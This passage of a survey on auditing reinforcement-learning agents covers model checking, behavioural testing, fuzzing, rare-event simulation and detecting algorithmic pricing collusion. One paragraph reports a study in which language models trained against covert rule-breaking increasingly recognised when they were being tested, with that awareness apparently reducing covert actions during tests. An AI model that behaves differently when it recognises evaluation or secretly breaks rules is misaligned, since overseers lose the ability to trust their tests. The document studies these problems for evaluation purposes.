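Gross also computed the average time the network takes to place an order of each size. An order of 19 units takes about 400 million steps, or more than half a million years, so it is possible in the model but irrelevant in practice. For seven sizes the expected time is infinite, and he concludes that the network never places those orders. The infinite times don't prove this, because the expected time is also infinite if the network might place an order but is not certain to. A reachability query that returned a probability of 0 would prove it.

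The network orders 14 units in 11.8% of the reachable states. When Gross replaced these orders with orders of six units and rebuilt the chain, the stockout probability fell only from 0.029 to 0.0287. Gross takes this to mean that the network places the larger orders when stocks are comfortable. But 11.8% is a share of states, not of time, so the network may simply be in those states very rarely. A further query using the steady-state operator could distinguish the two explanations.

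### Networks whose weights a language model wrote

The same procedure works for a network that nobody trained. In the preprint *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had two large language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write every weight of small policy networks as a number. Each language model received the PRISM model of the environment and the query. It could then repair the weights in two rounds, first using a list of states where the network's action was not optimal and then using Storm's result.

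| Environment | Query: the probability that the agent... | States, full process | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | reaches the goal on slippery ice | 17 | 0.822 |
| Taxi, two jobs | completes both jobs | 8,560 | 1 |
| Taxi, three jobs | completes all three jobs | 16,496 | 1 |
| Taxi, fuel reserve | completes both jobs and never carries a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel | 6,880 | 1 |
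| Stock market | raises its capital from 5 to 50 | 14,551 | 1 |

These are the sizes that Storm builds for the full process. Gross reports neither the sizes of the induced chains nor running times.

Each language model wrote three networks for Frozen Lake, three for the two-job taxi and three for the stock market. All 18 networks reached the best possible probability on the first attempt, to within 0.0001. Yet two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states. Their mistakes were in states where a wrong action made no difference to the two jobs.

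Another network, by contrast, met the fuel-reserve requirement with probability 1 while choosing an optimal action in 37.9% of states. The first round of repair raised that share to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. Storm's result revealed the problem, and one more edit by the language model fixed it. The share of states in which a policy acts well can therefore overstate or understate how reliably it meets a requirement, because a single mistake on the agent's route can matter more than thousands elsewhere.

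Gross then tested the six two-job taxi networks, unchanged, on three jobs. Four completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two did so with probability 0. As with the taxi networks in the earlier study by Gross and colleagues, nothing in the two-job chain distinguished the networks that succeeded from those that failed.

The failures in these experiments could have been found without a model checker. A policy that meets a requirement with probability 0 fails in every run, so one simulation of the repaired network or of the third job would have been enough. The checker is more useful for policies that succeed, because no number of successful runs can establish a probability of 1. The networks are also tiny, with at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and Gross acknowledges that the language models may have seen the public environments during their training.

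### How exact the results are

A result such as 0.029 is exact for the model the auditor supplied, but that model may not match the real environment. In the platelet model, Gross cut off daily demand at 20 units and rescaled the remaining probabilities, so the figure excludes days with higher demand. The result also assumes a memoryless policy. COOL-MC requires discrete states and actions, so it cannot directly handle a continuous quantity such as a steering angle.

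Even within the model, most checkers use rounded numbers and approximate the solution of the equations. A common method, value iteration, starts with 1 in the target states and 0 everywhere else, applies the weighted averages repeatedly, and stops when the values hardly change. Baier, Klein and colleagues warn in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* that this method can return inaccurate results.

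The robot with the charging dock shows how that can happen. Suppose it slips into the wrong aisle with probability one in a billion and goes to the dock with probability three in a billion. It still ends in the trap with probability 0.25. But if the program stops once no value changes by more than a millionth, it will stop after three rounds and report 0 for state 1. The values are still rising at that point, but by less than a millionth per round.

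Baier and colleagues study a remedy called interval iteration, which also computes a second set of values that starts too high and falls. The program stops only when the upper and lower values are close together, which guarantees the stated accuracy. For the robot, this would take billions of rounds. Storm can also calculate with exact fractions for some models and queries, although this can take much longer. In the language-model experiments, Gross instead allowed for numerical error by accepting any network within 0.0001 of the best possible probability. That margin is harmless when the best probability is 0.822 or 1, but it would be useless for the platelet model, where the best stockout probability is far smaller than the margin.

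## The case for behavioural testing

A tester who runs the agent on the real system doesn't need a transition model, because the system determines what happens next. If a loose floor tile sends the warehouse robot into the wrong aisle, that will happen during the test whether or not anyone knew about the tile.

Testing also avoids the problem of large state spaces. A structural audit has to process every reachable state, while the computation a test needs is proportional to the number of runs times the length of each run. The number of runs depends on how precise an answer the tester wants.

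Finally, tests weight states by how often they occur. A state that the agent enters once in a billion runs almost never appears in a trace, but a list of reachable states gives it the same weight as the starting state. In the platelet audit, test runs would have shown directly how often the network placed each order, at least for orders that were not very rare.

Many tests take place in simulators, because crashing a real vehicle is expensive. A simulator is also a model of the environment and can be wrong in the same ways. But the tester only has to sample the next state from it and doesn't have to write out all the transition probabilities.

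### How much a clean record proves

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as a starting state plus a key that fixes all the random numbers in the simulator. A test oracle then reads the trace of the run and returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure.

If a run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05:

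(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the tester can claim a failure rate below 1%. To claim a rate below one in a million, the tester needs about three million clean runs. If each run lasts a minute, the testing takes 5.7 years, or three weeks with a hundred copies of the system.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate is above 3/n, the tester will see n clean runs less than 5% of the time. One failure among the n runs raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

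The number of states does not appear anywhere in this calculation, but the result depends on several assumptions:

- **The runs are independent.** Repeating a test with the same start and the same key adds no evidence. Neither does much of a test series in which every run shares some favourable condition, such as a dry floor.
- **The starting states occur as often in the tests as in deployment.** A thousand clean runs from state 1 do not cover a robot that workers switch on in any aisle.
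- **The runs are as long as those in deployment.** If failures are rare and equally likely at every step, runs of 600 steps fail about ten times as often as runs of 60. But a battery that goes flat after 500 steps never causes a failure in the shorter runs.

The tests must also use the policy the owner will deploy. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* makes test cases repeatable by replacing a stochastic policy with one that always takes the most likely action. In the Crazy Climber experiment, that replacement hid every collision, so a tester could have collected millions of clean runs without learning that the original policy could collide.

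### Sampling the runs of a neural driver

When a policy does sometimes fail, the tester can estimate how often. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) does this for neural networks that drive a simulated car. Like COOL-MC, the method combines a network with a model of the environment, but it never builds the chain. At each step, a simulator passes the current state to the network, receives an action and draws the next state. The method repeats whole runs until the estimated probability is within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence.

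Racetrack is a benchmark in which a network drives a car on a grid. The network chooses among nine accelerations, including zero, and has to reach the goal line without hitting a wall. With probability 0.2 the chosen acceleration has no effect, as on a slippery road. Gros and colleagues limited each run to 10,000 steps.

The method's scaling was measured on a map of 30×33 cells, with each cell divided into up to 25 smaller ones. The largest version had almost 150 million states, yet it needed hardly more runs per starting cell than the smallest. Computing time per starting cell grew only linearly with the size of the map. The largest chain checked in the 2022 COOL-MC study had 1.8 million states, although that was a different task and the answer had no sampling error.

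The number of runs needed depends on the probability being estimated. By the usual approximation, estimating a probability p to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 38,400 · p(1 − p) runs. That is 9,600 runs if p is 0.5 and about 1,800 if p is 0.05. Gros and colleagues observed the same pattern. Barely trained networks crashed almost every time and well-trained ones rarely did, so both were quick to analyse, while networks in the middle of training took the longest.

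An error of 0.01 is acceptable when estimating a crash probability of 0.1 but useless when the probability is one in a million. Estimating a probability that small with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples may grow very large when events are rare.

### Searching for failures

A tester who wants to find failures, rather than measure how often they occur, can look where they are most likely. Fuzzing does this by altering promising tests again and again. In 2022, Pang and colleagues published MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for trained policies. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, rebuilt it together with a simpler version that works as follows:

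1. Draw starting states at random and run the policy from each.
2. Shift each start slightly and run the policy again. The change in total reward is the start's sensitivity.
3. Pick a start, favouring sensitive ones, alter it at random and run the policy from there.
4. If the run fails, record the failure. If it passes but earns less reward than the original, keep the altered start for further changes.
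5. Repeat from step 3 until the test budget runs out.

The full MDPFuzz also keeps starts whose traces look unlike earlier ones.

Each method had 5,000 tests per task. Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of seven tasks, which ranged from balancing a pole to driving in traffic. In the seventh, landing a spacecraft, all the methods did equally well. The policy for that task failed from only about 0.5% of starts, the lowest rate in the study. Mazouni and Gotlieb then ran it from four million evenly spaced starts and found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions, which should have favoured a guided search. This suggests that guidance may help least with policies that rarely fail, where testers need it most, though one task is little evidence.

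The search for unusual traces did not help. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures in every task, and the extra calculations more than doubled the running time in all but one. The original code also contained serious errors. In one task, it stored the final state of each run instead of the starting state, so later tests began where earlier ones had ended. Mazouni and Gotlieb believe this error was already present during the original evaluation. Auditors who rely on a testing tool therefore also have to check the tool.

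The number of failures a fuzzer finds does not give a failure rate, because the fuzzer is designed to return to bad starts. For the same reason, the 3/n bound does not apply to a fuzzing campaign that finds no failures.

A failed run also leaves open whether the agent could have done better. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) therefore look for the decision that caused the failure. They search for a failing run by looking ahead through the possible outcomes of the policy's actions and following those that appear closest to failure. For each state on that run, they then use a test oracle to check whether another policy could have guaranteed avoiding failure from there. If so, they call the state a bug.

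Finding a bug is not enough to identify the agent's mistake. If a car accelerates into a wall, the state in which it turned the last corner is also a bug, even if the turn was correct, because a better driver could still have braked. Jain and colleagues define a fault as a decision that can take the agent from a state where it could still guarantee safety to one where it no longer can. Their program finds faults by working backwards along the failed run.

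The tests covered neural policies on 13 variants of planning and control problems, including sliding-tile puzzles, a delivery truck and an inverted pendulum. Each version of the search ran 1,000 times on each problem. Where chance played a role, the guided search found many more failing runs than random sampling, except in two block-stacking variants where no version found a failure. The program then identified at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one. A developer can use this diagnosis to repair a single decision instead of retraining the policy and hoping that fixes the problem.

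To do this, the tester has to supply a model that lists every possible outcome of each action, though not the probabilities. The method therefore loses the advantage of needing no transition model, but it keeps the advantage in large state spaces. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) demonstrates this. Some of its problems have up to 80 integer variables, each bounded by 70. An algorithm that works backwards from all failure states ran out of memory while still listing them, even though its running time grows only linearly with the number of transitions.

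Searching forwards from the state in question settled almost every case within a second. The search stops as soon as it finds a policy that stays within a small set of safe states, and such a set often exists nearby. The algorithm that Jain and colleagues preferred can still fail badly, even on small problems. Schmalz and Jain construct some in which the number of paths it must follow doubles with each added layer, so 62 states are enough for more than a billion paths. Their replacement avoids this doubling and is about as fast as the earlier algorithm on the older problems.

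Such a search proves, within the model, that a safe policy exists from a single state, so this form of testing borrows from structural audits. The trained policy may still be unsafe from that state.

### Making rare events common

Fuzzing finds failures but doesn't measure how often they occur. Rare-event simulation can measure this if the tester knows where the danger comes from. Suppose that a simulated vehicle passes 20 junctions per run, that its brakes have a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each junction, and that a brake failure always ends the run in a crash. About 20 in every million runs then end in a crash. Estimating this rate by plain simulation with a relative standard error of 10% takes about five million runs.

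The tester can instead raise the probability of brake failure in the simulator to 5%, so that most runs crash. The tester then weights each crash by the run's true probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator. A crash at the first junction gets a weight of 0.000001/0.05, or 0.00002. Runs without a crash count as zero. The average over all runs estimates the true crash probability, and about 70 runs give the same accuracy as five million did before.

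This technique, called importance sampling, works only if the tester alters the conditions that cause failures. If most crashes come from fog, adding brake failures will not reveal them. Adaptive stress testing searches for the cause by training a second agent to choose the disturbances, rewarding it for causing failures and penalising it for choosing unlikely disturbances. It can find a likely route to failure, but it cannot by itself estimate the overall failure rate.

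In a preprint from October 2026, Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, use similar weights to combine old records with a few new trial runs. They consider an auditor who has traces from an older agent and wants to know the average reward of a new one. The records may contain few visits, or none, to states that the new agent would often enter. Their method, CAD, chooses trial runs ("probes") to fill these gaps:

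1. Estimate the transition probabilities from all the traces collected so far.
2. Compute the share of visits, d(s, a), that the new agent would make to each state s with action a.
3. Choose a probe policy that brings the combined traces as close as possible to these shares.
4. Run the probe policy and add its traces to the collection.

After three rounds, the auditor averages the recorded rewards, giving more weight to situations that the new agent visits more often than the traces do. To measure the gap in step 3, Li and colleagues use

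Ψ = Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a)

where q(s, a) is the share of visits in the combined traces. If the two sets of shares are equal, Ψ is 1. Suppose that the new agent spends 90% of its time in one situation and 10% in another, but that the second makes up only 0.1% of the traces. Then Ψ is 0.81/0.999 + 0.01/0.001, or about 10.8. Their bound on the squared error is proportional to Ψ divided by the number of traces, so the auditor would need about eleven times as many traces for the same bound. The probes also have to obey the environment's dynamics, which means that they cannot simply start in the neglected situation.

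Li and colleagues compared CAD with probes that include random actions and with simply running the new agent. The table gives typical errors (the root of the mean squared error) in the estimated reward:

| Task | Old traces | Probes | Random probes | Running the new agent | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with 15 states | 100 | 5 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Grid with 15 states | 100 | 200 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
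| Spacecraft landing | 1,000 | 10 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| Spacecraft landing | 1,000 | 200 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Driving | 500 | 100 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

The true reward is 3.0 on the grid and about 14 in the landing task, so an error of 4.9 is still large. The driving task uses nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, replayed in a simulator. CAD helps most when the auditor can run only a few probes. With more probes, running the new agent does nearly as well on the grid, and slightly better in the last row.

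These figures measure average reward, which can be high even if one run in a thousand ends in disaster. Li and colleagues leave estimating unusually bad outcomes to future work.

### Objections and the testers' replies

A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. Jain and colleagues ran thousands of searches on the block-stacking problems and found no failure. The policies may be safe there, or the searches may have looked in the wrong places, and we can't tell which from the results alone.

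Testers can reply that few machines come with a proof that they never fail, and that the 3/n bound gives owners a number they can use. They can also point out that formal proofs are often narrow. Most of the tools in the taxonomy by Marzari and colleagues check one decision at a time, and only three reason over many steps, whereas a test run covers a whole sequence of decisions. This reply is good when a failure rate of one in a thousand is tolerable, but poor when a single failure would be catastrophic, because the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the safety required.

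Another objection is that any test may end before the outcome occurs. Schmalz and Jain use a version of the game Flappy Bird in which the bird returns to the left edge whenever it reaches the right one, so a safe policy has to avoid the obstacles forever. No finite number of random runs can prove that a policy does this, but a search can, by finding a set of safe states that the bird never has to leave. The problem can arise even in a short task. In Racetrack, a car that drives in circles never crashes, so Gros and colleagues also measured the probability of reaching the goal.

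Testers reply that the owner of a robot with a ten-year service life needs a test that represents ten years, not a guarantee that holds forever. But if chance is involved and the service life is long, the tester has to either run the agent for that long or assume that failures do not become more frequent with time.

Average scores can also hide errors. A pricing agent that charges too much in half of its states and too little in the other half may still have the right average price. Gros and colleagues found an example when they compared a driving network after 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes. The average reward rose slightly and the car reached the goal more often overall, but the probability of reaching it from one area near the start of the track fell below 0.25.

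They noticed this because they had estimated the probability separately for every starting cell and drawn the results on a map. Testers can answer the objection by reporting results for each start instead of a single average. But the computation required then grows with the number of starts, which weakens the claim that testing takes no more computation in large state spaces than in small ones. The scaling experiments by Gros and colleagues took 158,377 hours of processing time. The maps also cover only starts at zero velocity, so most states were never used as starting points.

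Finally, an agent may act differently when it recognises a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, describes training two language models to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking rules. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after the training, the models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduces covert actions, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

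A frozen policy that depends only on its current input cannot treat a test differently from deployment unless the input differs. Testers of simpler agents can therefore prevent different treatment by using inputs recorded in deployment. That is much harder with a language model, whose input may be a long conversation with many clues that it is artificial. Structural audits face the same difficulty, because the auditor has to query the policy in states it has never encountered in use, and those queries may look artificial too.

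## Detecting collusion from the transition graphs of pricing algorithms

Firms collude when they keep prices above the competitive level instead of undercutting one another. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains that US courts generally require evidence that the firms agreed to do so. But Calvano and colleagues showed in a simulated market in 2020 that pricing algorithms can arrive at high prices without communicating. In such cases, a competition authority can study the prices or, if it has access to the algorithms, query their frozen policies and compute the transition graph.

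### Two sellers and 225 states

Eschenbaum and Meylahn use the market of Calvano and colleagues, in which two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time in every period. Each unit costs 1 to make. If firm 1 charges p₁ and firm 2 charges p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

and earns (p₁ − 1)·q₁. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm.

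At the competitive price, neither firm can earn more in that period by changing its own price. Under this formula, the competitive price is about 1.47 and gives each firm a profit of 0.223. The monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, is about 1.92 and gives each firm 0.337. The firms choose from 15 equally spaced prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each firm sees both prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states.

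The firms set their prices by Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table with an entry for every price in every state, 3,375 in all. The entry estimates the firm's profit from then on if it charges that price. Later profits are discounted by a factor γ per period, so at γ = 0.9 a profit in the next period counts for 90% of the same profit now. After each period, the agent adjusts the entry for the price it has just charged. During training, it usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries a random one, less and less often as training goes on. The frozen policy always charges the price with the highest entry.

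The auditor does not need a transition model for this market, which removes a major difficulty of structural audits. The next state is the pair of prices that the two policies choose, so the auditor can build the graph without knowing anything about customers. If the state also included demand or stock levels, the auditor would need a transition model.

To measure how collusive a pair of policies is, researchers use the Collusion Index:

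Collusion Index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the firms earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. An average profit of 0.28 gives an index of about 0.5. Unlike the graph, the index requires knowledge of costs and demand, which an authority may not have.

### The same prices from different policies

Suppose each of the two firms can charge only three prices: low (L, the competitive price), high (H, the monopoly price) and medium (M, halfway between them). There are then nine states. An authority has a record in which both firms charge H in every period.

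Very different policies could produce this record. The firms might charge H whatever happened before, or they might charge H only until one undercuts the other, then both charge L for one period and return to H. As long as nobody undercuts, both pairs of policies stay in the state (H, H), so the record contains no information about what the firms would do in the other eight states.

In the first case, a firm could raise its profit from 0.337 to 0.410 in every period by switching to M. In the second, it would gain about 0.07 in one period and lose about 0.11 in the next, when both firms charge L. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable if γ is above about 0.63. The threat of punishment keeps the price high even though the firms never have to carry it out.

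### Scoring attractors by their prices

The anonymous *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems*, from July 2026, describes an audit that finds every attractor and its basin, then gives each attractor an elevation score that compares its average price with the competitive and monopoly prices. The auditor sets a threshold, weights any elevation above it by the share of states in the basin, and adds up the results to get the Attractor Collusion Risk score.

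For example, suppose an attractor's price is 80% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, its basin contains 40% of the states, and the threshold is 20%. If the score multiplies basin share by the price elevation above the threshold, this attractor adds 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24 to the score.

An optional step retrains the agents without state information. Agents that cannot see past prices cannot punish undercutting, so if they also reach high prices, punishment is not the reason. The disclosure reports no results for any part of the method. Eschenbaum and Meylahn point to a similar approach in Zhou's (2026) preprint, *Beyond Price Traces*, which also classifies attractors by price level and basin size. Zhou combines the graph audit with tests on price traces and studies interventions that remove high-price attractors.

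As with the warehouse robot's trap, a large basin matters only if the firms can get into it. If they stay in a small basin, the score mostly counts states they never enter. The auditor also needs to know the competitive and monopoly prices, so this audit loses the advantage of working without information about costs and demand.

### Measuring the shape of the graph

In a preliminary draft from August 2026, Eschenbaum and Meylahn ask whether collusion can be recognised from the arrows of the transition graph alone, without the prices. They start with the three-price market because all of its Nash equilibria are known. There are 101 across different discount factors. In a Nash equilibrium, neither firm can increase its discounted profit by changing only its own policy.

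The researchers classify each equilibrium by the attractor with the largest basin. In 28 equilibria, both firms charge L at that attractor, for a Collusion Index of 0. In 48, they charge M, for an index of 0.70, and in 25 they charge H, for an index of 1.

Two of these graphs are simple enough to work through by hand. In the competitive one, both firms charge L in every state, so all nine arrows lead to (L, L). The collusive one uses the temporary punishment described above:

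(H, H) → (H, H)

(L, L) → (H, H)

each of the other seven states → (L, L)

The measures use only the largest basin, V, which includes its attractor, A. Let τ(s) be the number of steps from state s to A.

| Measure | Definition | Competitive graph | Collusive graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | max over v in V but not in A of the number of states s in V whose path to A includes v | 1 | 8 |
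| Attractor in-degree | (1/\|A\|) · Σ over a in A of the number of arrows into a | 9 | 2 |
| Average path length | (1/\|V\|) · Σ over s in V of τ(s) | 0.89 | 1.67 |
| Basin fraction | \|V\| / number of all states | 1 | 1 |
| Number of attractors | number of separate cycles in the whole graph | 1 | 1 |

In the competitive graph, each of the eight states outside the attractor lies only on its own path, so the maximum betweenness is 1. In the collusive graph, (L, L) lies on its own path and on those of seven other states, so the maximum is 8. Only (L, L) and (H, H) have arrows into the attractor. The path lengths are 0 for (H, H), 1 for (L, L) and 2 for the other seven states, so the average is 15/9.

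The punishment state is a bottleneck, because any firm that has undercut its rival has to pass through it before prices recover. Eschenbaum and Meylahn therefore expected collusive graphs to have higher betweenness, fewer arrows into the attractor and longer paths. They also expected larger basins and fewer attractors, since a collusive arrangement should recover from most disturbances. The averages over the 101 equilibria fit these expectations:

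| Measure | Competitive (28) | Partly collusive (48) | Fully collusive (25) | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | 1.00 | 5.33 | 7.52 | +0.94 |
| Attractor in-degree | 6.75 | 4.33 | 2.48 | −0.83 |
| Average path length | 0.85 | 1.38 | 1.96 | +0.87 |
| Basin fraction | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.00 | +0.83 |
| Number of attractors | 2.21 | 1.33 | 1.00 | −0.75 |

However, in 27 of the competitive group's 28 equilibria, the firms can also sustain a price above the competitive level, but through permanent punishment. For example, both firms may charge H until one undercuts and then charge L forever. (H, H) then leads to itself, and the other eight states lead to (L, L). Because (L, L) has the largest basin, the maximum betweenness is 1 and the audit classifies the policies as competitive, even though two firms that start at (H, H) will charge the monopoly price as long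 as neither deviates.

The correlation of +0.94 therefore comes mostly from comparing collusion that recovers after punishment with collusion that does not. Only one equilibrium in the comparison is competitive in every state. Eschenbaum and Meylahn tried measuring the attractor with the highest price instead of the one with the largest basin, but this did not solve the problem, and the correlation for betweenness fell to +0.02.

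### The measures on learned policies

Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of agents in the 15-price market, and each pair played for a million periods. At γ = 0.95, the value Calvano and colleagues used, even the least collusive of 500 pairs had an index of 0.13, so Eschenbaum and Meylahn also trained less patient agents to get competitive policies for comparison.

| γ | Pairs | Mean index | Maximum betweenness | Attractor in-degree | Average path length |
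|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.20 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 0.20 | +0.14 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.23 | +0.27 | −0.32 | +0.15 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 0.34 | +0.48 | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 0.57 | +0.70 | −0.54 | +0.41 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.65 | +0.73 | −0.56 | +0.24 |
| All | 1,800 | 0.39 | +0.67 | −0.67 | +0.57 |

The last three columns give correlations with the Collusion Index. Over all pairs, basin fraction (+0.14) and the number of attractors (−0.13) were nearly useless for detecting collusion, mainly because the competitive policies here, like the collusive ones, usually had a single large basin.

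Betweenness detects collusion well among the patient agents. Of the pairs at γ = 0.95 with an index above 0.8, at least half had a maximum betweenness of 223 or more, out of a possible 224. Almost every path in these graphs runs through one state before it reaches the attractor, as in the nine-state example.

The correlations vanish at γ = 0.1, where hardly any pairs sustained high profits and there was little collusion to detect. A bigger concern is that the overall correlations for in-degree and path length are stronger than those at any single discount factor. They partly reflect the difference between patient and impatient agents. An authority that compares firms with similar discount factors should expect the weaker correlations.

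In one of two robustness tests, Eschenbaum and Meylahn used Decentralized Q-learning, an algorithm that provably converges to an equilibrium in certain games, in a market with five prices and 25 states. Across 600 runs, the correlations were +0.66 for betweenness, −0.41 for in-degree and +0.55 for path length, so the pattern does not depend on one learning algorithm.

The other test builds on *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, in which Eschenbaum and Zahn observed that learned collusion breaks down when agents leave the environment in which they trained. Eschenbaum and Meylahn therefore took 500 pairs from different training runs at γ = 0.95 and had agents that had not trained together play each other without further learning. The mean index was 0.14, compared with 0.65 for the original pairs. Across the original and new pairs combined, the correlations were +0.69 for betweenness, −0.60 for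 in-degree and only +0.18 for path length.

But among the 500 new pairs, the correlation for betweenness was only +0.06, while the correlation for in-degree was still −0.46. The new graphs still had an average maximum betweenness of 89 out of 224, because each policy retained bottlenecks from its training. A market can therefore have a bottleneck even when its prices are close to competitive, so an authority that relied on betweenness alone could accuse the wrong firms.

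### How much an authority could conclude

With a correlation of 0.67, a straight line fitted to the measure explains about 45% of the variation in the index. An authority could not use the correlation alone to decide at what value of the measure to open an investigation, or to estimate how often it would be wrong. Eschenbaum and Meylahn give no error rates and no cut-off that would carry over to another market. They suggest using the measures as a screen to identify states and responses that deserve a closer look.

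Without price labels, the graph can also fail to reveal high prices. If both firms charge H in every state, all nine arrows lead to (H, H), and the graph has the same shape as the competitive one. This policy pair cannot be an equilibrium, because a firm could profit by undercutting, but learned policies need not be equilibria. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can sustain high prices without punishment. In the case it analyses, the table's value for undercutting stays at its initial value of zero, so the firm never learns that undercutting would be profitable.

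The attractor-scoring audit would catch these firms, since their only attractor has a high price. The authority could also catch them from an ordinary price record if it knew the competitive price. It could use the same record to catch firms that charge H under threat of permanent punishment, whereas the attractor-scoring audit would give their attractor a weight of only one ninth. The unlabelled graph is more useful for explaining high prices than for discovering them. Even the explanation is open to question, because *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports that policies are practically untrained in states the firms rarely visit.

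Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested their measures only in two-firm markets with at most 21 prices, and every additional firm, price or remembered period increases the number of states.

### Testing for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit that needs no access to the policies. It uses records that each seller's algorithm keeps while in operation. By their definition, a seller is not colluding if its prices are close to the best response to the market it faces, including its rivals' prices. To measure how far a seller is from this, they use calibrated regret:

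R = max over σ of (1/T) · Σ_t [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

Here p_t is the seller's price in round t, u_t(p) is the profit it would have made at price p if its rivals' prices had stayed the same, and σ is any rule for replacing prices, such as "charge M whenever you charged H". If both firms in the three-price market always charge H, each has a regret of about 0.07, because it could have earned that much more per period by charging M. The regret is the same whether or not the firms would punish undercutting, so the test also covers collusion without punishment.

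A simpler version would compare the seller's profit only with what it could have earned from one fixed price, but Hartline and colleagues show that this is too weak. In their example, a seller can recognise customers who are unwilling to pay much, and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, the same high price as its rival. No single price would have earned more, but replacing 0.66 with 0.60 while keeping the 0.30 price would have. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market without such private information in which two sellers still pass the simpler test while charging high prices in a substantial share of rounds.

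The practical difficulty is that nobody observes what a seller would have sold at a different price. The test from 2024 therefore requires the algorithm to charge every price now and then and to record the probability of each. If it charges a price with probability 0.01 and sells one unit, the auditor counts 100 units at that price in that round, and zero in every round with a different price. On average, this gives the correct demand, but the estimates vary a lot. A sufficient number of rounds is

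T = 2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k · p_max/ε)² · (1/π_min + 1)²

where k is the number of prices, p_max the highest price, α the permitted probability of error, ε the margin of error in the regret and π_min the smallest probability with which the seller charges any price. For 15 prices up to 1, with α and ε both at 0.05 and π_min at 0.01, the formula gives about 17 billion rounds. The true requirement may be much lower, but Hartline, Wang and Zhang accept that the large bound makes the method more suitable for online markets with very frequent sales. For comparison, building the graph for 15 prices takes 225 queries to each policy.

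The requirement to try every price also excludes the frozen policies that a graph audit handles best, because these policies charge a single price in each state. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For prices that the seller never charges, the auditor assumes the demand that would make the regret largest without contradicting the data. This keeps a colluding seller from passing for lack of evidence. However, a competitive seller that never varies its price could fail, because the auditor cannot rule out that the seller would have sold just as much at a higher price.

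In both versions, the auditor sets a range of plausible costs and uses the one that makes the seller's regret smallest. In the three-price market, H becomes the best response to H if the unit cost is 1.33 instead of 1, so firms charging the monopoly price would pass if the auditor's range included 1.33. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same weakness in simulations, where Q-learning sellers showed high regret when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely but low regret when the range extended far above the true cost. The regret test therefore depends on good cost information, which Eschenbaum and Meylahn's graph measures don't need, but unlike those measures it doesn't require access to the policies.

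### Coordination that leaves each bidder's record unchanged

Regret tests examine one seller at a time. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe coordination that can pass such audits. They study bidders in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so collusion lowers prices instead of raising them.

Suppose that two bidders each bid 50 in half of the rounds and 100 in the other half. If they do so independently, at least one of them bids 100 in three quarters of the rounds, and the seller receives 87.5 on average. If they always make their low bids in the same rounds, the seller receives only 75. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases. (Taking turns would be a mistake, because then someone would bid 100 in every round.)

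The bidders need only a shared random signal to coordinate, which they could compute from public information about each auction and a secret key. If the signal is fresh in every round, each bidder's sequence of bids has exactly the same probabilities as it would under competition. Any test that uses only one bidder's history will therefore flag colluding bidders only as often as it wrongly flags honest ones, however much data it has. The proof fails if the signal persists from one round to the next, because successive bids by the same bidder are then correlated.

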